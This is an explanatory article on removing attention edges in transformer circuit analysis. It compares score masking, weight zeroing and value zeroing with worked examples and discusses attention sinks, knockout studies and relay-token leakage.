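# Removing attention connections in transformer circuit analysis: methods and their effect on results

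## What an attention edge is and what removing it tests

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind today's large language models. It splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), keeps a vector of numbers for each token position, and updates these vectors layer by layer until the vector at the last position yields a prediction of the next token. Most of the computation in a layer handles each position separately. Only attention moves information between positions, so any output that depends on earlier tokens, such as repeating a name from three sentences before, requires attention.

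Attention also produces a table of weights showing how strongly each token reads from the others. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour. They recount that researchers began visualising attention soon after transformers appeared, and that a dispute followed over whether the weights explain much. A large weight shows that one position reads heavily from another, but not that the output would differ without that reading. To test this directly, researchers can cut the connection, run the model again and compare the outputs.

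### Inside one attention head

Each layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel. Take one head, and let $x_i$ be the vector at position $i$ as it enters the layer. The head multiplies $x_i$ by three learned matrices to get a query $q_i = x_i W_Q$, a key $k_i = x_i W_K$ and a value vector $v_i = x_i W_V$. To settle how much position $i$ reads from position $j$, the head compares the query at $i$ with the key at $j$. Their dot product, divided by the square root of the head's dimension $d_h$, is the attention score $s_{ij}$ (many papers say "attention logit"). A softmax then turns all the scores of one query into attention weights:

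$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(s_{im})}, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

The sum stops at $i$ because GPT-style models let a token read only itself and earlier tokens. The weights are positive and add up to one. With them the head takes a weighted sum of the value vectors, and an output matrix $W_O$ maps the result back to the width of $x_i$:

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j W_O$$

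These formulas are from Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, with the layer and head indices dropped. Where the layer $l$ and head $h$ matter, they appear as superscripts, as in $a_{ij}^{l,h}$. Real models also normalise $x_i$ first, and many build position information into the queries and keys, but neither detail changes what follows.

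The layer adds the outputs of all its heads to the vector it started from, giving $x_i + \sum_h o_i^h$. A feedforward block (MLP), which works on one position at a time, then adds its own output. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. At position $i$, a later layer receives the original token embedding plus everything the earlier layers added there. The original transformer paper described stacking the heads' results and multiplying them by one large matrix. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) showed that this is equivalent to the additive description. The additive description is much easier to use for ablation because every head, and every term inside a head, is a separate summand.

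An attention edge contributes one such term, $a_{ij} v_j W_O$. The edge is the connection through which query position $i$ receives information from key position $j$ in a given head and layer. A 20-token prompt gives 210 edges per head, or 30,240 across the 144 heads of the small GPT-2 model.

Elhage and colleagues stress that the term's two factors are separable: the queries and keys determine $a_{ij}$, which sets how much a head reads from each token, while the value and output matrices determine $v_j W_O$, which is what the head moves. But as they acknowledge in a footnote, $a_{ij}$ also depends on the score of every other key, through the softmax denominator. For example, if three keys have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the last score rises to 2, the first weight drops to 0.42, even though nothing about the first token has changed. Kamath, Ameisen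 and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, encounter the same competition when they try to explain attention patterns, since explaining why a head attended to one position may require explaining why it didn't attend to the others. Removing an edge therefore also requires deciding what happens to its share of the attention. Cutting it before the softmax redistributes that share among the other keys, while cutting it after the softmax leaves the other weights unchanged, so they sum to less than one.

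### Circuits, ablation and two senses of "edge"

Ablation means disabling part of a network to see what breaks. The researcher overwrites an internal value during a run, lets everything downstream recompute, and measures the change. If $m$ is a number that summarises the output, and $f_{\setminus E}$ is the model with a set $E$ of edges cut, the effect of the cut on input $x$ is

$$\Delta(E) = m(f(x)) - m(f_{\setminus E}(x))$$

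A common choice for $m$ is the logit difference, the model's raw score for the right next token minus its raw score for a chosen wrong one.

There is some disagreement about what should replace the original value of a whole component, such as the output of a head. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, list zeros, the average over a dataset, and the value from a different input. They cite the objection that zeros and averages push the model too far from activations that could occur. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, add that an activation of zero has no special meaning. An attention weight of zero does, because it means that position $i$ receives nothing from $j$. Deletion is therefore a more natural operation on edges than on components, though the resulting head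 output can still be one the model never produces on its own.

Ablation is the main tool for finding circuits, which are subsets of a model's components that together carry out a task. The standard example of such a task is indirect object identification, where the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some researchers define a circuit as the *smallest* subset that can perform the task. Heimersheim and Nanda note that in much of the literature, researchers only check that the subset is sufficient and never test whether it is the smallest.

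Circuits also have edges, but these differ from attention edges. A circuit edge runs through the residual stream at one token position, from the output of one component to the input of a later one, for instance from a head in layer 2 to the query input of a head in layer 7. Removing it tests whether the later component uses the earlier one's output. Conmy and colleagues automate a procedure that starts at the model's output, overwrites the incoming edges to see which ones matter, and then repeats the test on the components those edges came from. An attention edge instead connects two token positions within one head, so removing it tests whether one token uses what it reads from another.

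The two fit into a single graph if every component gets a separate node at every position. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, build such a graph. Edges within a position are ordinary circuit edges. In addition, "crossing edges" link each head at position $i$ to the same head at every position $j \le i$, with three crossing edges per pair:

- The value edge swaps $v_j$ for its value on a contrasting prompt and leaves all weights alone.
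- The key edge swaps $k_j$. This changes $s_{ij}$ and, through the softmax, every weight of query $i$.
- The query edge swaps $q_i$, but only inside the one score $s_{ij}$.

Together the three cover one attention edge, divided by the information it carries. Testing each with a real intervention would take too much compute, so the method estimates the effects by computing how the swap would change the head's output and multiplying that change by the gradient of the metric.

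Haklay and colleagues separate positions because earlier automatic methods summed each edge's scores over the whole prompt. An edge with a large positive effect at one position and a large negative effect at another then looks unimportant. On the Mary-and-John task in small GPT-2, summing over positions before taking absolute values replaced 17.1% of the top 1% of edges, while changing only the data sample replaced 3.9%. Summing can also rank an edge with small effects everywhere above one with a large effect at a single position, and the figures for that error are about the same.

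On a second task, where the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a plausible later year, position-aware circuits matched the model's behaviour about as well as position-blind ones while using orders of magnitude fewer edges. Some of that difference comes from how the circuits are defined, because a position-blind circuit has to include each of its edges at every position, even where the edge has no effect. The method also needs prompts that share a structure. Inputs of different lengths have to be divided into labelled spans that come in the same order in every example.

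### Attention sinks

Before automatic methods, researchers often drew a circuit's links between positions by hand, connecting two positions wherever a head attended strongly from one to the other. Haklay and colleagues object that strong attention may not indicate a causal connection, and the attention sink is the clearest reason to agree.

A sink is a token that receives a lot of attention from many queries but carries little information. In language models it is usually the first token, often a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) marker, which has no content. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in LLaMA and other widely used models, the first token frequently receives the highest attention in 98% of heads.

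The usual explanation starts from the fact that attention weights sum to one. Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so three keys that all score −5 each get a third of the attention, just as they would if they all scored 0. When no key is relevant to a query, a head that gives them all equally low scores would therefore still write an average of irrelevant value vectors into the residual stream. A fourth key that scores five points above the rest would take 98% of the attention. If its value vector is close to zero, the head's output is also close to zero, and the head is effectively off for that query.

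Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, make the last step exact. If a sink $s$ receives at least $1-\epsilon$ of the attention and the head's output has length at most $\delta$, then

$$\lVert v_s \rVert \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V_{\max}}{1 - \epsilon}$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the length of the longest value vector (values and output measured in the same space). A head that is nearly silent while attending almost only to one token must have a tiny value vector there. They also show that some sinks are nothing of the sort. In pretrained vision transformers, which process image patches in place of words, one group of sinks had value vectors less than a fifth of the normal length, while another had vectors of ordinary length and spread the same update to many positions.

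In their interventions on the near-silent group, setting the sink's value vector to zero changed the final representations very little, as expected. Removing the attention to the sink was substantially more disruptive, presumably because the freed attention shifted to ordinary tokens, whose content the head had been keeping out. This evidence comes from images, and language models could differ in detail, but attention weights sum to one in both.

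### What a cut can show

Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy circuit in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination of the two words by raising the score of "Prize". If the attention edge from "Peace" to "Nobel" is cut in that head, the prediction fails. The edge was therefore necessary for this output, given everything else the model does.

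Restoring only what the head copied, in a run on random words, is not sufficient to bring back "Prize", because the neuron also needs "Peace". In their terms, breaking a working run tests what is necessary to maintain a behaviour, repairing a broken run tests what is sufficient to restore it, and neither result implies the other. When a behaviour requires two parts, as here, breaking either one disrupts it, but repairing only one does not restore it. When either part is enough on its own, repairing one restores the behaviour, but breaking one has no visible effect.

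That second arrangement is a problem for edge cutting because transformers contain a fair amount of redundancy. In the Mary-and-John circuit, some heads stay idle until an ablation disables the heads that normally supply the name, and then they take over. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which these backups restored about 70% of what was lost, which leaves the original effect smaller but still detectable. Kamath and colleagues found the same thing when they edited the inputs that steer attention in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they froze the attention patterns of all the heads they weren't editing, they needed fewer than half as many edited heads for the same effect. So a cut that changes nothing is weak evidence that the model ignores the edge. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey of a related technique, concludes more generally that necessity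 and sufficiency hold only relative to the interventions and contexts tested.

Both tests can be run on the same circuit. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) first identifies circuit edges that suffice to recover a task, then removes the highest-ranked ones from the full model. Removing 20 edges reduced the score for surviving behaviour to below 0.1 in every model. Removing other sets of 20 edges had no comparable effect, and a search for a backup circuit found no strong one. These controls matter more than the drop itself, because removing enough of almost any part of a model will impair it.

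If cutting an edge changes the output, the cause may be the missing information or something the cut set off elsewhere in the head. Experiments that replace activations raise the same concern. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) lists assumptions that such experiments tend to leave unstated, including that the intervention does not activate a previously dormant parallel circuit. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, would therefore accept an ablation as evidence that the intervention changes behaviour on the prompts tested, but not that the ablated part is *the* mechanism.

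A successful cut also doesn't show where information is stored. In the Nobel example, the link to "Prize" is in the neuron, and the edge only delivers one of the neuron's inputs. Even the delivered information may not come from the token the edge points to, because by layer $l$ the vector $x_j$ already contains information that earlier layers moved there from other positions. For example, Kamath and colleagues hypothesised that when the correct option in a multiple-choice question is "(B) 1945", the model first copies the letter B onto the token "1945", and the final position then reads the letter from there. If so, cutting the edge to "1945" would stop the model from answering "B", and a reader could wrongly conclude that the model had needed the year.

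## Removing an edge before or after the softmax

Cutting an edge removes the term $a_{ij} v_j W_O$ from a head's output at position $i$. Researchers can do this by changing the score $s_{ij}$, the weight $a_{ij}$ or the value vector $v_j$. For a single edge, changing the weight has the same effect as changing the value, but changing the score has a different effect. The difference is negligible in some heads and larger than the effect under study in others.

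### Score masking, weight zeroing and value zeroing

Score masking removes an edge before the softmax. After the head computes the scores of query $i$, the researcher replaces $s_{ij}$ with minus infinity and then applies the softmax. Since $\exp(-\infty) = 0$, key $j$ gets a weight of zero and adds nothing to the denominator, so the other weights grow. GPT-style models already use this method to stop tokens from attending to later ones. Their causal mask adds 0 to the score of every permitted pair and minus infinity to the score of every forbidden pair, and masking an edge forbids one more pair. Masking chosen edges this way, usually over a window of layers, is called attention knockout.

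Weight zeroing removes an edge after the softmax. The head computes the attention weights of query $i$ as usual, and the researcher sets $a_{ij}$ to zero before the head sums the value vectors. The other weights don't change, so the row sums to $1 - a_{ij}$, where $a_{ij}$ is the original weight.

Value zeroing replaces $v_j$ with a vector of zeros and leaves the attention scores and weights unchanged. Position $j$ still receives its normal share of the attention but contributes nothing to the head's output. In its usual form, value zeroing affects every query that attends to $j$, because a head computes one value vector per position and all queries share it.

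Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues (2023) introduced value zeroing in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* to measure how much each token contributes to the representation of another. It zeroes the value vector of one context token at a time and records the cosine distance between the old and new representations of the token of interest. A large distance counts as a large contribution. They measured the effect on the output of the whole layer, including the feedforward block, whereas many earlier scores were based only on the attention weights. *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (2024) later used the method to trace which of several cues in a text shape a model's representation of a target word. That study scaled the scores to sum to one within each context, so they give only the relative sizes of the contributions.

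### Which of these are the same operation

Zeroing the value vector $v_j$ only for query $i$ gives the same head output as weight zeroing. The term $a_{ij} v_j$ in the query's sum becomes $a_{ij} \cdot 0$ under value zeroing and $0 \cdot v_j$ under weight zeroing. Both equal zero, and neither intervention changes any other term. The two differ only in the attention pattern, which still shows the old weight after value zeroing.

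Zeroing $v_j$ for all queries is therefore the same as zeroing the weight of every edge that points to $j$ in that head. Within one layer, the output at position $i$ depends on its own row of attention weights and not on which edges were cut for other queries, so one run shows the effect of cutting the edge to $j$ separately for every $i$. This no longer holds once a later layer runs on the altered vectors, because position $i$ can then read from other positions whose edges to $j$ were also cut.

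Score masking is the same as weight zeroing followed by renormalisation. Let $T$ be the set of keys to cut for query $i$, and let $a = \sum_{m \in T} a_{im}$ be their total weight. After masking, the weight of a remaining key $j$ is

$$b_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{m \notin T} \exp(s_{im})}$$

Now divide the numerator and the denominator by the original softmax denominator, the sum over all keys. Each exponential turns back into an original weight:

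$$b_{ij} = \frac{a_{ij}}{\sum_{m \notin T} a_{im}} = \frac{a_{ij}}{1 - a}$$

The right-hand side is what a researcher gets by zeroing the weights in $T$ and dividing the rest by their sum.

Muhammad, Shivkant and Subramani (2026), in *Mask2Cause*, prove a more general version. Their network forecasts several time series at once and learns a gate between 0 and 1 for each pair of series, which controls how much one can read from the other. Adding the logarithm of the gate to the attention score has the same effect as multiplying the attention weight by the gate and renormalising. A gate of 0 cuts the edge, since $\log 0 = -\infty$. They left the renormalised product out of their comparison of ways to apply the gate because it is equivalent to their own method.

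The formula for $b_{ij}$ also settles where the freed attention goes. Every remaining weight grows by the same factor, $1/(1-a)$, so key $j$ gains

$$b_{ij} - a_{ij} = a \cdot \frac{a_{ij}}{1 - a}$$

The remaining tokens divide the freed weight in proportion to the weight they already had. If one token had three times the weight of another before the cut, it still does afterward. The queries and keys within the head do not change, so the head does not recompute which of the remaining tokens is most relevant.

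The equivalence holds only if at least one key is left unmasked. If a researcher masks every key, the softmax divides zero by zero. *From Attention Masks to Inert Zero-Vector Tokens* (2026) points out that some alternatives to the softmax can give individual tokens a weight of exactly zero, but the weights can't all be zero as long as they must sum to one. Score masking therefore cannot represent a query that attends to no keys, whereas weight zeroing can, with the head's output becoming zero.

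### A score of zero does not remove an edge

Multiplying the score by zero instead of setting it to minus infinity leaves the edge in place, since $\exp(0) = 1$.

Suppose a head has four keys with scores of 3.40, 2.71, 1.39 and 0. Their exponentials are about 30, 15, 4 and 1, so the weights are 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02. Multiplying the second score by zero lowers that key's weight from 0.30 to 1/36, or about 0.03. Multiplying the fourth score by zero leaves the weights unchanged, because that score is already zero.

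Multiplying a score by zero before the softmax can also increase attention to the key it was meant to remove. Subtracting 5 from all four scores leaves the weights unchanged, since the softmax depends only on the differences between scores. But multiplying the second score by zero then raises it from −2.29 to 0, which increases the second key's share of the attention from 30% to about 81%.

Setting a score to zero doesn't remove the edge even in sigmoid attention, which turns each score into a weight separately, because a plain sigmoid maps zero to one half. Subtracting a finite positive number $c$ from a score before the softmax only weakens the edge, multiplying its weight relative to the others by $e^{-c}$.

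Published formulas can be misleading about how a mask is applied. *Scaling Graph Reasoning in Language Models with Learnable Graph Positional Encodings* (Porras-Valenzuela, Arora and Ribeiro, 2026) defines the causal mask conventionally, with entries of 0 and minus infinity, but prints it with a multiplication sign. Taken literally, this would zero out the permitted pairs. The sign is presumably a notation error, since a mask with these entries only makes sense when added to the scores.

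### How the head's output changes

Because the output is a weighted sum, the effect of each cut has a short exact formula. Write $u_j = v_j W_O$ for what position $j$ would add to the output at full weight. As before, $a$ is the total weight of the removed tokens. Let $r$ be the weighted mean of $u_j$ over the removed tokens and $s$ the weighted mean over the remaining ones (without subscripts, so not a score):

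$$r = \frac{1}{a}\sum_{j \in T} a_{ij} u_j, \qquad s = \frac{1}{1-a}\sum_{j \notin T} a_{ij} u_j$$

The original output is a mixture of the two, $o = a r + (1-a)s$. Weight zeroing deletes the part that came from the removed tokens:

$$o_{\text{zero}} = (1-a)s = o - a r$$

Score masking leaves the average of the remaining tokens at full strength:

$$o_{\text{mask}} = s = o + a(s - r)$$

Weight zeroing therefore changes the output by $-a r$, score masking changes it by $a(s-r)$, and the two results differ by $a s$. The two outputs always point in the same direction, but the masked output is longer by a factor of $1/(1-a)$. This factor is 1.05 if the removed tokens held 5% of the attention, 2.5 if they held 60%, and 50 if they held 98%.

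Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026) derive the same identities in *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition*, with the signs reversed because they subtract the altered output from the original. They also state that the identities hold as long as the vectors entering the head stay fixed. These vectors are fixed in the first layer where a researcher cuts an edge. From the next layer on, the two methods give the heads different input vectors, so the queries, keys and values may all change.

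Weight zeroing compares a token with nothing, so removing the token changes the output by whatever it added to the sum. Score masking instead compares the token with the average of the other tokens the head reads. Even if a token held 90% of the attention, masking it has no effect on the output when the other tokens average to the same vector as the one removed.

Weight zeroing is also additive within a head, so cutting two edges of the same query changes the output by the sum of the changes from cutting each one alone. Score masking isn't additive, because the effect of each cut depends on the average of the attended values, and earlier cuts change that average.

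### A worked example

Return to the head with weights 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02. Suppose that the first key is an attention sink, the second is a name that the model needs for its answer, and the other two are unimportant words. To keep the numbers simple, replace each vector $u_j$ with a single number, say its effect on the logit of the right answer: 0 for the sink, 2 for the name, −1 and 1 for the others. The head's output is

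$$0.60 \cdot 0 + 0.30 \cdot 2 + 0.08 \cdot (-1) + 0.02 \cdot 1 = 0.54$$

Cutting each edge in turn gives the following outputs, with the change from 0.54 in brackets.

| Edge cut | Weight | Value | After weight zeroing | After score masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sink | 0.60 | 0 | 0.54 (0) | 1.35 (+0.81) |
| Name | 0.30 | 2 | −0.06 (−0.60) | −0.086 (−0.63) |
| Third word | 0.08 | −1 | 0.62 (+0.08) | 0.67 (+0.13) |
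| Fourth word | 0.02 | 1 | 0.52 (−0.02) | 0.53 (−0.01) |

The methods give nearly the same result for the name. Masking the name frees 0.30 of the attention. The sink has six sevenths of the remaining attention, so under the redistribution rule it receives six sevenths of the freed attention. The sink's value is zero, so most of the freed attention has no effect.

The two methods give very different results for the sink. Weight zeroing has no effect, because the sink had no content to remove. Score masking multiplies the other three weights by 2.5, which raises the weight on the name from 0.30 to 0.75. Ranking the four edges by the size of the change would therefore put the sink last with weight zeroing and first with score masking. The head's output would rise by 0.81 if it couldn't see the sink, but this rise doesn't measure information from the sink, which supplied none about the answer.

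When both edges are cut together, the effect of score masking is not the sum of its separate effects. Weight zeroing gives −0.06, a change of −0.60, which is the sum of the separate changes. Score masking gives −0.6, a change of −1.14, although the separate changes of +0.81 and −0.63 add up to an increase of 0.18. With the sink also masked, the softmax gives all the weight to the two remaining words, which are unimportant.

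Real sinks have small but nonzero value vectors, so zeroing the attention weight on a sink may not be harmless. In *Beyond the Sink Interpretation*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Its BOS token looks like a typical sink, but zeroing the token's value vector raised the robot's success rate by 13.2 points in one run and 6.0 in another.

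### Whether the output should shrink

The argument for renormalising predates the current work on circuits. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested whether the attention weights of text classifiers identify the inputs that matter. They ran the final classification step normally, then again with some attention weights set to zero and the rest renormalised, and compared the predictions. By the equivalence above, the second run is score masking. They renormalised because the document representation would otherwise shrink towards zero in a way that never occurred in training, and the model's response to such a vector might be a poor guide to its normal behaviour.

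This worry is reasonable, but it applies more strongly to their models than to a transformer. Their classifiers used the attention output as the document representation and passed it directly to a linear layer. In a transformer, a head's output is only one of many terms in the residual stream, so shortening it disturbs the model less.

A head with a sink also routinely produces short output vectors. If the head in the worked example had put the name's 0.30 on the sink, the weights would be 0.90, 0, 0.08 and 0.02, and the output would be −0.06, the same as after weight zeroing. In general, weight zeroing has the same effect as moving the removed attention to a token whose value vector is zero. If the head often attends to such a token, the model could well have produced the same output without intervention.

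A better argument against weight zeroing is that its result depends on where the origin of the value space lies. Mudarisov and colleagues note that adding the same vector to every value changes the effect of deleting a weight, but not the effect of deleting it and renormalising the rest, which is equivalent to masking. Adding 3 to all four values in the example makes them 3, 5, 2 and 4, and the output becomes 3.54. Masking the sink still raises the output by 0.81, but zeroing the sink's weight, which had no effect with the original values, now lowers it by 1.80.

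Some models, including GPT-2, add a learned bias to every value vector. When the attention weights sum to one, the head's output includes the whole bias regardless of which tokens it attends to, so the bias carries no information about any token. Zeroing an edge with weight $a$ still removes a fraction $a$ of the bias. Moving the bias from the value vectors to the layer's output would therefore change the measured effect of weight zeroing but not the model's predictions. Score masking has the same measured effect in both versions.

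Muhammad and colleagues found a related problem when they trained networks with a gate that didn't renormalise. The size of a token's output then depended on how many connections survived and how strong they were. They think this favoured keeping gates open during training just to preserve the scale. Recovery of the true connections, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.99 to 0.78 on one benchmark and from 0.82 to 0.74 on another, though the second drop is within the reported spread. Ablation doesn't involve training a gate, so that pressure is absent, but the output's scale still depends on the remaining connections in the same way.

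Score masking can also mislead when information is duplicated. Suppose that a head reads two tokens, such as two mentions of the same name, each with weight 0.5 and value 2, so its output is 2. Zeroing the weight of one mention lowers the output to 1. Masking it leaves the output at 2, because the other mention then receives all of the attention. The masking result correctly indicates that the head doesn't *need* this mention, but is misleading as a measure of the mention's contribution, which was half of the output. Masking the other mention alone also leaves the output unchanged, so a researcher who tested the two edges one at a time could conclude that the head uses neither.

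Renormalising may have affected Serrano and Smith's findings. In the vast majority of their test cases, removing the most attended item did not change the classifier's decision. This surprised them, because many of the models attended to ten or fewer sentences. They suggest that the evidence for a topic is often spread over a document, so that any of several sentences would suffice. If so, renormalising would have made the effect of removing a sentence harder to see, because when every sentence is evidence for "sports", the average of the remaining sentences is too, and renormalising keeps that average at full strength.

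### When the two methods agree

The two results differ by $a s$, so they are close if the removed attention weight $a$ is small or if the weighted average $s$ of the remaining $u_j$ is small. The length of $a s$ is at most $a$ times the length of the longest $u_j$. If an edge has 2% of the attention, the choice of method can hardly matter within that head.

Zheng and colleagues report a case of this kind. The first and last tokens of each planned movement sequence received 5.4% of the attention that went to movement tokens. Masking them changed the success rate by +3.2 points, and zeroing their values changed it by +2.8 points. These results fit the formula but test it only weakly, because neither change was distinguishable from zero.

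Even when the removed weight is large, the methods give similar results if a sink remains after the cut, as it did in the example when the name's edge was removed. The sink receives most of the freed attention, which keeps $s$ small. This no longer holds when the researcher also cuts the sink, or when the head has no sink with a small value vector.

The methods diverge most when the removed tokens held much of the attention and the remaining ones carry strong, consistent content. Removing a sink is the obvious case, but the same problem can occur at early positions in a text. The second token of a prompt has only two keys to read, so a single cut can remove half of its attention or more. Cutting a long span has a similar effect. For example, blocking the last position from reading an entire question removes the sum of many weights, so $a$ can be large even if each weight is small.

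Weight zeroing and score masking can change a head's output in opposite directions. Suppose a head splits its attention evenly between a token with value 1 and one with value 2, so its output is 1.5. Cutting the token with value 1 by weight zeroing removes its contribution of 0.5 and lowers the output to 1. Cutting it by score masking raises the output to 2, because the softmax shifts its attention weight to the token with the higher value.

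Renormalising does not always disturb the head's output less than plain deletion. Mudarisov and colleagues show that it is less disruptive exactly when $\lVert r - s \rVert < \lVert r \rVert$, that is, when the vector $r$ for the removed tokens is closer to the vector $s$ for the remaining ones than to zero. In the worked example, this holds for only one of the four edges, the one to the fourth word. It tends to hold when a researcher discards many similar tokens. Mudarisov and colleagues did this in nine language models by keeping only the most attended tokens of every query, and found that renormalising could substantially reduce the number of tokens a model needed for its predictions to stay close to normal.

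## Choosing which tokens, heads and layers to cut

Cutting an attention edge requires choosing a query token, a key token, a head and a layer. Even a short prompt has tens of thousands of edges. Cutting them one at a time would be slow, and most single cuts would change little because the same information can travel along other edges. Researchers therefore cut edges in groups, such as every edge from the last token to a name, and how they chose the group affects what they can conclude.

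### The first knockout study

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva et al., 2023) introduced attention knockout to study how a model completes a sentence such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". The subject of this sentence is "Beats Music", and the other words express a relation. The model predicts the next word at the last position, so attention has to bring information about the subject and the relation to that position.

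They took their prompts from CounterFact, a dataset of simple facts, and used only those that the model completed correctly. This gave 1,209 prompts for the largest GPT-2 model (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers of 25 heads) and 1,199 for GPT-J (6 billion parameters, 28 layers). To stop position $i$ from reading position $j$ in layer $l$, they changed one entry of the causal mask $M$ in every head:

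$$M_{ij}^{l,h} = -\infty \quad \text{for all heads } h$$

This is score masking, applied to all heads at once. (The paper prints the condition on the two positions the wrong way round, with the query before the key. The causal mask already forbids such pairs.)

The main experiment always used the last position as $i$. It cut that position's edges to the subject tokens, to the other tokens, or to itself, in a window of 9 consecutive layers for GPT-2 and 5 for GPT-J, just under a fifth of the layers in each model. For a two-token subject in GPT-2, one run removed 2 tokens × 25 heads × 9 layers = 450 edges. The experiment moved the window through the model and measured how much the probability of the original answer changed at each step.

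Blocking the subject tokens in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens in earlier layers lowered it by 35–45%. The last position therefore seems to receive the relation first and the subject later. Geva and colleagues found the same order when they separated the prompts that begin with the subject from those that don't, so word order alone doesn't explain it.

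A knockout shows when important information arrives, but not what that information is. To identify it, they translated each layer's attention output at the last position into words. For 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, the top word in at least one layer was the model's eventual answer. This fell to 30.2% when they blocked the subject tokens and to 31.5% when they blocked the other tokens. They concluded that the last position uses the relation to select the right fact from what the model has gathered about the subject, which would explain why the relation has to come first.

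They also narrowed down which subject token matters by blocking all but one. In GPT-2, the probability typically fell by 50–100% when the last subject token was among those blocked, but usually didn't change when only that token was left unblocked. This is plausible because the causal mask lets only the last token of a name attend to the whole name. At "Beats", for example, the model has no access to "Music".

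Blocking attention to the first position in the prompt lowered the probability substantially, whichever word stood there. When Geva and colleagues repeated the experiment with the edges to that position intact, the largest drop from blocking the subject tokens was 40% instead of 60%. In layers 5–20 of GPT-J, the drop from blocking the non-subject tokens shrank from about 20% to less than 5%.

An attention sink should behave this way under score masking. The answer also never came out as the top word when the last position could read *only* the first position, which is consistent with a sink. So up to a third of the 60% may have nothing to do with the subject's content. The two peaks remained, however, and the conclusion about the order depends on them. Value zeroing matches Geva and colleagues' method only in blocking the token's own content, although they remark that the two have the same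 blocking effect. Value zeroing doesn't redistribute attention, so the first position would probably have stood out less.

Leaving the first position uncut is a precaution that changes the experiment little, even when the subject opens the prompt, because the later tokens of the name carry most of the information. If the subject is a single token at the start of the prompt, this isn't possible. Adding a BOS token before the prompt then helps because it gives the attention sink a separate position.

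### Leakage and relay tokens

Cutting an edge in one layer still allows information to pass between the two positions in other layers. Geva and colleagues list this leakage among the limitations of their method. The residual stream keeps what earlier layers added to it, so if the last position received information from the subject in layer 10, cutting the edge in layer 20 does not remove that information.

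Information can also leak through other tokens. Attention can move it from the subject to a token between the subject and the last position in one layer, then from that token to the last position in a later layer. Cutting the edges between the subject and the last position in every layer doesn't block this path, because neither step uses them. In a model with 36 layers, there are 630 possible pairs of layers for each intermediate token.

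Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, explain unusually clearly what their knockout leaves intact. They studied vision-language models, which turn an image into a sequence of tokens and process it together with the text. Most of the models they tested answered worse when the question came before the image than when it came after. To see why, they masked the edges from the final position, where the model produces its answer, to a chosen span of tokens in all 36 text layers of Qwen3-VL-8B. The table gives the change in accuracy on 250 yes/no items, selected regardless of whether the model answered them correctly. Without any cut, accuracy was 0.576 with the question first and 0.588 with the question last.

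| Span the answer position cannot read | Question before image | Question after image |
|---|---|---|
| Question | +0.004 | −0.056 |
| Image | −0.096 | 0.000 |
| Random text of the same size | +0.004 | −0.008 |

Only the drops of 0.056 and 0.096 are statistically distinguishable from zero.

A model can still answer when its answer position cannot attend to the question because, as Abhinandan and colleagues point out, the question is still in the prompt and every other position can attend to it. In the early layers, the punctuation after the question and the instruction to answer yes or no take up some of the question's content, and the answer position then gets it from them. The cut therefore measures only what direct attention to the question adds to the information that arrives through these other tokens.

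They use this to explain why accuracy fell only from 0.588 to 0.532. But always answering "yes" would get about half of such items right, so the cut removed roughly two thirds of the model's margin over guessing. Because that margin was so small, it is hard to tell how much the relays contributed.

Relays also complicate the result for question-first prompts, where cutting the edges to the question had no effect. The image tokens come after the question in these prompts, so they can read it, and Abhinandan and colleagues show that they do. When one image was paired with two different questions, the image tokens' final vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.825 if the question came first and exactly 1 if it came last. Cutting the edges to the image may therefore also remove information about the question. They note that the knockout isolates direct reading, but their summary that the question's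 position controls "what the answer is computed from" goes further.

To stop the tokens in between from relaying information from the source, a researcher has to cut their queries to it too. When Abhinandan and colleagues extended the cut to the whole span after the question, the loss from blocking the image in question-first prompts rose from 0.096 to 0.204. They found this version less clean and treat it only as supporting evidence. Cutting a token off from every later position is close to deleting it from the prompt, so the result can show that the model needs the token, but not which position needs to read it.

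### How many layers to cut at once

Geva and colleagues cut several layers at once to reduce leakage. They also tested windows of 1, 5, 9, 13, 17 and 21 layers. Wider windows produced larger drops, but the two peaks appeared at every width except in GPT-2 with a single-layer window, where blocking the relation tokens had no noticeable effect. They suggest that the model processes the relation over several layers. Testing only single layers in GPT-2 would have led to the wrong conclusion that the last position doesn't need to attend to the relation tokens.

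A wide window makes it harder to tell which layer matters. If the last position reads the subject only in layer 30, a nine-layer window includes that layer whenever its centre lies between layers 26 and 34, so the plot shows a plateau nine layers wide.

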